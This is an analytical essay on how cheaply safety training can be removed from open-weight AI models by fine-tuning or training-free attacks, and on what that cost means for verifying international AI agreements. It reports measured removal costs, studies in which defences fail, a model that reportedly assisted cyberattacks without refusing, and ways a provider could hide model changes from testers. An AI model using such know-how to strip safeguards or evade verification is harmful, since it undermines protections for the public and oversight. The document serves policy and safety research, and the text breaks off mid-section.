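# The cost of removing AI safeguards and what it means for verifying agreements between states

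## Safeguards, their removal, and what an agreement between states would verify

An AI safeguard is training or filtering that makes a model refuse, or fail to help with, dangerous requests, such as how to make a biological weapon. Developers train their models to refuse, and many also add filters that screen users' messages and the model's answers. Anyone who has a copy of the model can leave the filters off and, at little expense, train the refusals away. Researchers who study the release of AI models therefore try to measure the removal cost, which is the compute, data, skill and time needed to undo a model's safeguards. It is much less clear whether that cost also matters for agreements between governments.

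Suppose two governments agree not to run an advanced model until it has passed a set of safety tests. Inspectors from one country test a model in the other's data centre and record that it refuses every request for help with weapons. Both governments accept the result. A week later, the inspected government's engineers copy the model and train the copy a little further, until it answers the questions the original refused. The original is unchanged and would still pass the tests. Could the cost of making the second version have deterred the government, or does that cost matter only for people with far less money, such as criminals, terrorists and hobbyists?

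The United States and China are discussing parts of such an arrangement but are still far from letting in each other's inspectors. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. Ten days after those remarks, President Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody gave details of what the guardrails would be or how they would apply.

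### Weights, copies and fine-tuning

A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall it. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only by sending requests to them.

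Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of data. Companies routinely use it for purposes such as making a model better at legal drafting, but it can also train a model to stop refusing requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also lists pruning, merging one model with another and direct editing of the weights among the ways a later holder might tamper with a model. A developer considering an open release therefore has to consider a range of altered models, and cannot rely on filters, since the new holder need not install them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, likewise finds safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from hosted ones.

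That contrast applies to the public, however. A government may well hold the weights of a model that everyone else can only use through a website, because it paid for the model or because the developer is subject to its laws. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagine that future major AI projects will involve states. If they are right, hosting a model does not keep the weights from its own government.

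### Refusals and alignment properties

"Safe" can refer to two properties of a model. One is refusal, which limits the user: the model turns down certain requests, whoever makes them. The other is alignment with the operator, the body that runs the model and sets its tasks. An aligned model follows its operator's intentions and does not deceive it. A model can have either property without the other. One that faithfully helped its operator design a nerve agent would be aligned but would lack a refusal. Another might refuse every such request and still falsify the results of work its operator had given it.

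When a company serves the public, a model's refusals protect other people from users the company doesn't know. When a government runs a model for its own purposes, it is both user and operator, so the refusals are a limit it has placed on itself. It may have an obvious reason to want them removed, for instance if the forbidden task is a military one, but it has no comparable reason to want a model that deceives its own officials. A government that promises to keep the refusals therefore gives up something it might find useful, whereas one that promises to keep the model aligned mostly commits to what it would want anyway, though it might do the job badly if it is in a hurry. An engineer who removes the refusals may also hope to leave the model's alignment unchanged, but whether training can separate the two so neatly is an empirical question.

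Scher and Thiergart also consider a mixed case, in which AI systems are designed to follow a set of agreed principles, including a refusal to violate international agreements. This refusal would bind the operator itself, which is what a treaty partner would want. Scher and Thiergart think this design is probably feasible for the systems of 2024, given substantial effort and a few years of research, but possibly extremely difficult for later systems, where they compare it to the general problem of alignment. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their report states more bluntly that no defence so far can stop a determined attacker who has the weights from bypassing such a specification. In the case of the two governments, the attacker would be the model's lawful owner.

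### The parts of removal cost

A single price for removal hides several different costs, and they weigh differently on different people.

Compute is the chip time that the extra training uses. Researchers measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or chip-hours (one high-end AI chip running for an hour). Data means the examples used in that training, and how hard they are to get depends on which safeguard the developer used. A model trained to refuse usually still has the underlying ability, so the remover only has to uncover it. If the developer kept the dangerous material out of the original training, the model may lack the ability, and the remover has to find the material and train the model on it. Skill is the knowledge needed to train a model of that size and to tell afterwards whether the training worked. Time matters most to someone who expects a visit from inspectors or the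 police.

Besides the money spent, removing a model's safeguards may make it worse at the work its holder wanted it for. Someone could spend almost nothing on chips and remove every refusal, but lose much of the model's competence in chemistry. A measurement that reports only whether the refusals are gone will not detect this loss.

Tamper resistance is how much adversarial fine-tuning a model's safeguards can withstand. Experimenters often measure it in training steps, each of which is one round of adjustment to the model's weights. Step counts are convenient for comparing methods of protection, but they are a poor guide to how much time or money an attack takes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that an attack requiring thousands of steps may still take very little of either. The survey also finds that research on tamper resistance has concentrated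 on fine-tuning, so a model that scores well may still be vulnerable to other kinds of tampering.

### Declaring, verifying and enforcing

Scher and Thiergart define verification as the processes or tools that give one party to an agreement (here, a government) greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) borrow two terms from computer security. The Prover is the party trying to show that it has complied, and the Verifier is the party trying to find out whether the Prover has.

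In the scheme that Baker and colleagues set out, the Prover first declares which large groups of AI chips it has and what it uses them for. The declaration includes the model weights, training data and code, preferably provided through technology that lets the Verifier run tests without obtaining the secrets. The Verifier then checks the declaration for accuracy, meaning that the training happened as described, and for compliance, meaning that the declared model has the properties the rules require. Safety tests are part of the compliance check. The Verifier must also look for what the declaration leaves out, such as undeclared work on declared chips or an undeclared data centre.

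Enforcement comes after verification, and different people may carry it out. Baker and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies compliance with nuclear commitments and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly by reporting to the United Nations Security Council. In an AI agreement, the other parties might respond with sanctions or export controls, or stop complying themselves. A Prover that refuses to cooperate may still face consequences, since the parties can treat the refusal as a sign of a violation or define it as one. However, a violation could continue even after a Verifier correctly identifies it, if nobody is willing to act on the finding.

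To find undeclared work, Baker and colleagues rely on compute accounting, which checks whether declared, permitted work explains all of a party's AI chip time. They limit their claims to work on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for months, and warn that their methods may not cover rules that a party can break with a small amount of compute. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning may fall into that gap.

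### Why a passed test does not cover a later copy

A verified snapshot is the exact version of a model that inspectors tested and accepted. What does the other government learn from having one?

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, divide any claim that a system is safe into two assertions. The first is that somebody tested a particular configuration and found it safe. The second is that the system people later use is that configuration. To formalize the second, they let *i* be an identifier, such as a model's name, and *r*(*i*; *c*) be the configuration it refers to in circumstances *c*, which might include the date, place and user. The identifier is stable over a set of circumstances *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*. Without stability, the safety claim may be true of some system, but nobody can tell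 which one.

Product names do not meet this condition. The company behind a hosted model can change the weights, the standing instructions or the filters without changing the name, usually for innocent reasons. Ristea and Mavroudis examined 69,600 observations of a field that OpenAI supplies to help customers notice such changes, covering six model names over two months. They found that none of the names was stable enough, even those with a fixed date. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what AI companies disclose after release, found no provider with a documented way for outsiders to confirm that the model being served is the one in the published evaluation. Ristea and Mavroudis also describe how a provider could hide a change by tuning the new system to give the old answers to questions a tester is likely to ask.

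Even if a model failed the test, its behaviour alone would not show whether it had poor safeguards from the start or somebody had removed good ones by fine-tuning. Baker and colleagues give this as a reason why a Verifier may need to know a model's training history.

Two governments that allowed each other into their data centres could do much better than customers can. Inspectors could identify the snapshot by a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that, for practical purposes, changes if anyone alters a single weight. To confirm that the same weights run in testing and in deployment, Scher and Thiergart suggest using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that could run only code that both sides had approved. They doubt existing chips are secure enough against a capable state.

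Even if the chips were secure, a matching hash would prove only that the model on the inspected server is the one that passed. It would not rule out an altered copy on another server, because that copy has a different hash and its owner will not offer it for inspection. The other government needs assurance that no altered version is running anywhere, which testing the snapshot cannot provide. MIRI therefore says that many policy goals may require monitoring every copy of a deployed model, which it considers difficult but perhaps achievable if strong security keeps the weights inside a small number of data centres. An open-weight model can no longer be contained this way once it is released.

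### Governments, non-state groups and three positions

Both governments and non-state actors might make an altered copy, but their resources are very unequal. Scher and Thiergart assume that the violator is one of the most capable governments, ready to spend billions of dollars on AI and potentially billions more on evading verification. They therefore want verification and enforcement to raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude. Non-state actors are hobbyists, criminal or terrorist groups, and other private actors not working for a government. They will rarely have built an advanced model of their own, so they have to start from weights that somebody else published or failed to protect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users of open-weight models lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and the worry is about the highly motivated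 few.

Non-state groups can matter to an agreement between states even though they don't sign it. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its developers to many other actors, crosses borders, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the management of open-weight models an area of mutual interest for that reason. Two rival governments could each want the safeguards on the other's published models to be hard to remove, whatever they suspect about each other's private copies.

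There are three positions on how much the cost of removing safeguards helps an agreement between states. The first is that it does not restrain governments at all, because any party able to build or host an advanced model can easily afford it. The second is that a higher cost helps by slowing diffusion, since fewer non-state groups could then turn a published model to dangerous use. The third and most ambitious is that developers could make safeguards so hard to remove, for example by keeping dangerous material out of the original training data, that even a government would find removal slow, expensive or difficult to hide. The disagreement is largely about whether inspectors could detect a small modification and who would want to make one.

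## What removing safeguards has been measured to cost

In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). They needed one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, and reported the work in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*.

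Within a year the price had fallen again. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) used a single GPU to remove the refusals from two versions of Meta's next model, Llama 3. This took one minute for the version with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes for the version with 70 billion. With the slower method that was then standard in the industry, the two jobs took 5 and 45 minutes, and Volkov estimated the cost of renting the GPU at under $0.50 and under $2.50. Better algorithms had cut the GPU time needed from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Meta, by contrast, was hiring hundreds of people to assess its models' answers to try to make them safe.

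These prices cover chip time only. Volkov already had two sets of training examples from earlier projects, the smaller with about 5,000 questions and answers, and the $2.50 does not include the work of producing them. The test for harmful answers counted any attempt at an answer, regardless of quality. The altered models did about as well as the originals on general exam-style questions, so the removal had probably not damaged them much, but their answers to dangerous questions may still have been wrong. However, somebody has to do the work only once for each model, because the alteration fits in a file of under 100 megabytes that anyone with a copy of the same model can add to it.

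When removal costs a few dollars, making it cheaper still changes little. Researchers have since concentrated on whether developers can make it expensive.

### Defences and outside tests

Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for training a model so that its refusals survive later fine-tuning. The developers of these methods often report that a defended model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial fine-tuning examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports much weaker results from independent tests, in which the best defences withstand several hundred fine-tuning steps and many fail within dozens.

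Part of the gap may come from different units. A training step usually processes several examples, so at 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples take only 625 steps. An inventor who claims 10,000 examples and a tester who finds several hundred steps could be describing the same resistance. The difference in units doesn't explain claims several times larger, where the strength of the attack seems to matter more.

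Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test for comparing models and defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which already had published defences applied. They ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of model and attack and kept the most damaging result, as a patient attacker would. They scored the altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. They counted a result only if the altered model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

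For each of the 21 models, at least one attack reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 within that limit. Even fine-tuning on harmless data, as a company might do for its own purposes, weakened the refusals somewhat.

When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on lost competence and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. That model would comply with almost any request, but its answers would be of little use to the person asking.

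One of the published defences, TAR, trains a model against simulated tampering. It lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but even before any attack it also lowered the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to about 0.18. Some of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences themselves on three models, and again found none that withstood the full set of attacks. They also tuned two of the defences against a deliberately weak attack that stopped after 64 steps and used training data that was only 2% harmful. Against this attack, one defence, Booster, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version, every score was 0.82 or higher, with or without the tuning, so a developer who had run only the weak attack could have honestly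 reported that the defence worked.

Most of this evidence comes from small models, but size alone does not seem to protect a model's refusals. In early tests on larger models, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.86 under one attack and a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93, both somewhat higher than their 8-billion-parameter relatives.

An attacker may not need fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two well-known attacks that involve no further training on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and defences meant to resist fine-tuning. One defence, SEAM, is designed to make a model's general ability collapse if someone fine-tunes it on harmful material. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model protected by SEAM, the more effective attack raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 2% to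 73% on one set of requests and from 0% to 96% on another. TAR did better, with a rise from 5% to 26% on the first set, but it again made the model worse at ordinary work. The model with TAR scored 47% on a standard knowledge exam, compared with 68% for the undefended model.

Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of 96 variants of the shortcut worked, which favours the attacker. Ten variants chosen in advance still achieved 85% of the full rate on average, so this way of counting explains little of the result. Kuo and colleagues also designed a defence against the shortcut, which lowered the success rates but not to their level before the attack.

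### Why suppressed knowledge comes back cheaply

Kuo and colleagues think these defences fail because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. A model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it processes enormous amounts of text. Safety training comes later and leaves most of that knowledge in place.

Very few examples may be enough to remove a model's safeguards. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used just 51 to remove them from Llama 3 models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. To measure how much dangerous capability this exposed at each size, they multiplied a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology by the rate at which it complied with dangerous requests. A model that answered 80% of the questions correctly but complied with only a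 tenth of the requests would score 0.08, or 0.8 if it complied with all of them.

With the safeguards removed, larger models scored higher because they contained more knowledge. Multiple-choice accuracy is very different from the ability to make a weapon, so the score is more useful for comparing models than for judging how dangerous any one of them is. But the pattern suggests that an attacker using the same small set of examples gets more from a larger model.

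### Knowledge the model never learned

A developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they searched the training documents for technical terms associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, they discarded every document with two or more such terms, which removed 8% to 9% of the total. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute in every version.

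The test used public questions about related but harmless biology instead of real weapons knowledge, and left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43% of the four-option questions right and the strictly filtered one 35%, where guessing would give 25%. In a harder format, in which the model never saw the options side by side, the scores were 36% and 24%, so the filtered model did no better than chance. The filtered model did nearly as well on a broad exam of general knowledge, scoring 43% against the unfiltered model's 45%.

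O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary text with no biology in it did not teach the filtered models the missing topics, but it quickly undid the defences added after pretraining.

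No other defence discussed here comes close to this result. It fits Kuo and colleagues' explanation, since a filtered model has little hidden knowledge to bring out. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues describe 10,000 steps as "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. An attacker who can manage 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise for several thousand more. A better-designed attack might also have succeeded sooner, so the experiment does not show that an attack always needs 10,000 steps.

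The filtered models could still use dangerous information if they were given it. When researchers supplied the summary of a relevant scientific paper along with a question, the models answered well. Adding a later-stage defence helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. It is uncertain how much this helps an attacker, since a person who has found the right paper could read it themselves.

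Filtering may also work only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can remove precise facts, which come from a small share of the training documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Other teams that filtered toxic text did not consistently get more robust models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and for some narrow scientific topics. The paper leaves open whether filtering could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

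### The chip time for one attack

The usual estimate of training compute is

*C* = 6 × *P* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

For the heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, *P* is 6.9 billion and *D* is about 300 million, so *C* is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If an H100, a common high-end AI chip, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, the attack takes roughly nine hours on one chip. The models were originally trained on 550 billion tokens, so the attack needed less than a thousandth of the compute used in that training.

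The same calculation works for larger models, but many of them use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count towards *P*. Moonshot AI's paper *Kimi K2.5* describes a Chinese open-weight model with one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. The table uses the same 300 million tokens for that model and for a hypothetical one with 49 billion active parameters, at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

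| Model | Active parameters | Compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 6.9 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 9 | $26 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ | 40 | $120 |
| Hypothetical larger model | 49 billion | 8.8 × 10¹⁹ | 61 | $184 |

Both the chip speed and the price are assumptions, although the price is in line with the 2024 ceiling of $2.50 for 45 minutes on an older chip. The time the attack took is a better check. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, and an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. They ran the attack four times. If the 17 hours cover all four runs, each took 8.5 chip-hours, very close to the estimate. If they cover only one run, the estimate is too low by a factor of four, and renting the chips would cost about $100.

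Either way, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* looks about right in suggesting that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Every sum in the table is negligible for a government, and many individuals could afford them.

### Costs outside the chip bill

Data is probably the largest cost these estimates leave out, at least for a filtered model. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used a ready-made collection of 24,453 scientific papers, while Dombrowski and colleagues needed 51 examples to bring out knowledge the model already had. The collection belongs to a larger research project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good fine-tuning data on a comparable subject could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require much expert time, perhaps a thousand times as much as the chips. Dangerous material might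 be even harder to assemble. But nobody knows how good the data has to be, and a cruder collection might be enough.

Failed attempts would raise these costs, because researchers usually report the cost of a run that worked, after they have found settings that suit the model. If an attacker needed 40 trials, the number Hossain and colleagues allowed for each attack, the nine-hour run would grow to about 345 chip-hours and cost roughly $1,000. For the hypothetical model with 49 billion active parameters, 40 full-length trials would cost a little over $7,000. These are high estimates, since an attacker would probably abandon the worst trials early.

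None of the experiments' cost figures includes skilled labor. Specialists ran the experiments, and a week of a specialist's salary would exceed every figure in the table. A less experienced person might take much longer. A longer attack requires more chip time but not more skill, because the hard part is getting the first run to work.

Memory matters mainly for the biggest models, because a model that doesn't fit in one chip's memory has to be split across several. Volkov puts the memory needed to fine-tune all the weights of a 65-billion-parameter model at more than 780 gigabytes, which would fill about ten H100s. At the same ratio, a model with a trillion parameters would need around 150, since all of its parameters have to be in memory even though only 32 billion are active at a time. Methods that adjust only a small number of extra parameters need much less memory, and compressing the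 model reduces the need further, which is how one GPU was enough for Llama 3 70B. Still, storing a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 H100s. The attacker might need those chips for only a couple of hours, but would have to rent them together and know how to make them work as one machine.

### The largest open-weight models

The table's figures for models of this size are calculated, not measured, and a real attack could be harder or easier. Developers have published little that would help determine which. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in March 2026, identifies only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

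Government institutes have begun to test such models themselves. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing bodies jointly evaluated the successor to Kimi K2.5, focusing on how well it can carry out cyberattacks. The news site Forkast reported that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that its weights became available for download on July 27, 2026.

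According to Forkast, the evaluators concluded that K3's safeguards "did not prevent" it from attempting to exploit computer systems, and that it helped develop attacks "without pushback". The findings were preliminary and came from a simulated environment. If they hold for the published weights, removing safeguards for those tasks costs nothing, because K3 has no effective refusal to remove.

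## The case that removal cost does not restrain governments

According to the first of the three positions, the cost of removing safeguards would stay trivial for a government even if developers managed to raise it a lot, so an agreement between states cannot rely on that cost.

Most of the premises come from Scher and Thiergart, although they write about verification in general and not about removing safeguards. They assume the violator is a leading government with billions to spend and physical access to the AI chips. In their view, verification and enforcement should make a violation so much harder that, for example, a prohibited training run would take more than 100 times as long.

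Even a hundredfold increase in the cost of removing safeguards, which would be a major achievement for a developer, would raise the cost for Llama 2-Chat 70B from $200 to only $20,000. That amount would be negligible for a government that spends billions of dollars on AI.

The conclusion holds even if the starting price is higher. Removal might cost $50,000, for example, if the attacker had to assemble good data for a filtered model. A hundredfold increase would raise that to $5 million, which would stop most private groups but not a government that badly wanted the result.

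Published attacks may also understate what a government could do. Researchers usually look for cheap methods because they want to show how little an attacker needs. Scher and Thiergart similarly warn that when an AI company uses a method because it saves money, a government may still be able to use others. At $3 per chip-hour, $10 million would buy about 3.3 million chip-hours, roughly 100,000 times the chip time O'Brien and colleagues report for their heaviest attack. A defence that withstood everything a university team could afford might still fail against an effort of that size.

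### What different attackers can spend

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), written to help AI companies protect their weights from theft, sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class describes the people, time and money behind a single operation. The last column of the table shows how many times more expensive a $200 removal would have to become to use up the operation's whole budget.

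| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Increase over $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | 5 times |
| OC2: professional opportunist | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | 50 times |
| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million | 5,000 times |
| OC4: standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | 100 | A year | $10 million | 50,000 times |
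| OC5: top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 5 million times |

If the cost of removal rose a hundredfold, to $20,000, OC1 and OC2 operations could not afford it. That sum would be 2% of the budget of an OC3 operation, the class that includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, and 0.2% of an OC4 budget. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. For a top-priority operation, $20,000 would be 0.002% of the budget.

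The classes are rough. Nevo and colleagues describe them as thresholds on a continuum, and OC3 also covers disgruntled employees, who have far less money than a crime syndicate but already have access to the company's systems. But RAND has kept the scheme. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five classes to the theft of AI companies' research methods.

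Because the OC categories describe thieves, they probably understate the resources of a government that wants to alter its own model. Most of an OC4 or OC5 budget would go on getting into somebody else's network or building. A government that already holds the weights can spend that money on removal instead. The same RAND report lists only two further requirements for running a model without restrictions once someone has the weights: knowledge of the model's design, and computing power, which it put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. A government already running the original model would have both.

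Much poorer states could pay too. Nevo and colleagues cite an allegation that North Korea spends 10% to 20% of its military budget, or around $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. If that is roughly right, a $10 million removal would cost no more than 2.5% of its cyber spending.

### When cheating pays

A government that can afford to violate an agreement may still decide not to. Game theorists study this decision using inspection games, models in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who might gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s.

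*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) illustrates the reasoning with a passenger on Munich's public transport who cares only about money. The passenger will buy a ticket as long as the fare is no more than the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being checked. If the fare were €3 and the fine €60 (both invented figures), inspectors would have to check at least one passenger in 20.

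Avenhaus then applies the idea to a state that has signed an arms control treaty. The state gains something if it cheats undetected, loses something if inspectors catch it cheating, and neither gains nor loses if it complies. It will comply if the probability of detection is greater than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

His model has no term for the expense of committing the violation, but it is easy to add one. Let *B* be the government's gain from an undetected violation, *L* its loss if caught, *c* the cost of removing the safeguards and *p* the probability of detection as the government judges it. The government gets *B* with probability 1 − *p*, loses *L* with probability *p*, and pays *c* either way. Cheating therefore pays when

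(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* − *c* > 0

Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives *B* − *c* > *p*(*B* + *L*). The probability of detection at which cheating stops paying is therefore

*p*\* = (*B* − *c*) / (*B* + *L*)

If *c* is zero, this is the same threshold as in Avenhaus's model. A higher removal cost lowers *p*\*, so inspectors can deter the government with a smaller chance of catching it.

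How much a higher removal cost helps depends on the size of *c* compared with *B* and *L*. Suppose, using invented figures, that an undetected violation is worth $1 billion to a government and that getting caught would cost it $4 billion in sanctions and lost trade. Whether removal costs $200 or $20,000, *p*\* is 20% to three decimal places. At $10 million, 50,000 times the lower price, *p*\* is 19.8%. In all three cases, a 15% chance of being caught by inspectors would not deter the government, but a 25% chance would.

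With these values, each additional $50 million of removal cost lowers *p*\* by one percentage point, so halving *p*\* to 10% would take a removal cost of $500 million. The other governments could achieve the same by raising the expected penalty from $4 billion to $9 billion, which may be difficult but is at least something trade sanctions can do.

A dollar of removal cost does deter a government more than a dollar of penalty, because the government always pays the removal cost but pays the penalty only if it is caught. When the chance of detection is 20%, adding $10 million to the removal cost has about the same effect as adding $50 million to the penalty. This would be a good reason to invest in tamper resistance if developers could raise the removal cost by hundreds of millions of dollars, but no defence that researchers have tested comes close to that.

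Small flaws in the inspections could also cancel out the benefit of making removal more expensive. In another version of his model, Avenhaus allows for false alarms, in which inspectors accuse a state that has complied. False alarms weaken deterrence because they make complying less attractive. If a compliant government has a 1% chance of facing a false accusation that would cost it $1 billion, compliance costs it $10 million on average. If removing the safeguards also costs $10 million, the two effects cancel out and *p*\* goes back up to 20%.

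These results depend on the violation being worth a great deal. If the gain were only $20 million and the loss $80 million, a removal cost of $10 million would cut *p*\* from 20% to 10%. According to the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), a model of deterrence needs political values as well as technical ones such as detection probabilities. Nobody can look up what an unrestricted model is worth to a particular government, and a government that already has one might gain almost nothing from altering another. The case for ignoring removal cost is therefore strongest for governments that expect a large military or economic advantage, which are also the ones an agreement most needs to restrain.

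A private group with $10,000 to spend, the ceiling for OC2, can easily afford a $200 removal. It cannot afford one that costs $10 million, however much it would gain and however unlikely anyone is to catch it. Even the hundredfold increase to $20,000 would exceed its budget. A rise in cost that moves the government's threshold by a fifth of a percentage point therefore keeps the group from obtaining a model without safeguards, unless somebody gives it an altered copy.

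### Cheap for a government does not mean harmless

The argument implies that the cost of removing safeguards does not stop a government, but removal by a government could still matter.

The formula for *p*\* contains only the cheating government's own gains and losses. Avenhaus gives the inspecting side separate payoffs, which are highest if the state complies, lower if the inspector detects a violation, and lowest if a violation goes undetected. None of these values affects whether the other state cheats. A government might gain $1 billion by using an altered model to design weapons that did many times that much damage to its rival's security, or gain the same amount from a use that hardly affected the rival. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the government wanted the altered model for and what other models it had, and one cannot infer either from the cost of removal.

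If anything, a low removal cost should make the other government more worried, because only the risk of detection and the penalty would then deter removal. An agreement that includes a promise to keep a model's refusals would have to rely on those two deterrents, or reduce what a government could gain by breaking the promise.

Research on tamper resistance could still be worth the money. The example of the group with $10,000 suggests that a defence that is useless against one kind of attacker could be decisive against another.

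### Skill and time

Critics of the argument could reply that removing safeguards takes skill and time as well as money. Even a rich government might have few people who can retrain a very large model, and it might want them for other work.

The example already allows for an expensive team, though. Ten specialists at $1 million a year each, a generous invented figure, would together cost the $10 million that lowered *p*\* from 20% to 19.8%. A government also has to find these specialists. The RAND classes are weaker evidence that it can, because the 100 people in an OC4 operation are experts in subjects such as cybersecurity and intelligence gathering and may know little about training AI models. But a government that has developed an advanced model, or can call on the company that did, has access to people who know how to train it. The objection is stronger for a government that only downloaded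 another country's open-weight model and has no such company at home.

The same RAND report cautions against judging a state by the full cost of one attack, because states with permanent teams and tools can reuse them and spend much less on each attack. Similarly, a government that had worked out how to remove the safeguards from one model would probably find the next one easier, particularly if the same company had built both.

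Time could matter more than skill, because a longer project gives inspectors more chances to discover it. The aim of inspections, in the treaty wording that Avenhaus and Krieger adopt, is to deter a violator "by the risk of early detection". Suppose that inspectors have a 2% chance each month of discovering a secret removal project. If the project takes one month, the government faces a 2% risk, far below the 20% that would deter it in the earlier example. If it takes 12 months, the probability of detection is

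1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 21.5%

which is just enough. A defence that forced a government into a year of detectable work could therefore deter it even if the work itself cost very little. Time has this effect by raising *p*, whereas money acts through *c*, which is why the two can give such different results.

Existing defences do not delay removal by nearly that long. The measured attacks ran for between a minute and about 17 hours. Collecting the training data might take weeks or months, but much of that work is finding and sorting documents, which does not require large numbers of AI chips and so leaves less for an inspector to detect. The government may also want to use the altered model for years. In that case, most of its risk of being caught would come after the removal, and a few extra weeks at the start would increase the total only slightly.

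A delay could also reduce *B*. A government in a crisis might have no use for an altered model that would not be ready for six months. However, it could avoid this problem by altering the model in advance, just as it would prepare any other weapon or tool it expected to need at short notice.

### Why a hundredfold increase matters for training

Scher and Thiergart's own standard is that violations should cost 100 times as much. This seems at first to contradict the position, because there would be little reason to raise the cost if cost did not restrain governments.

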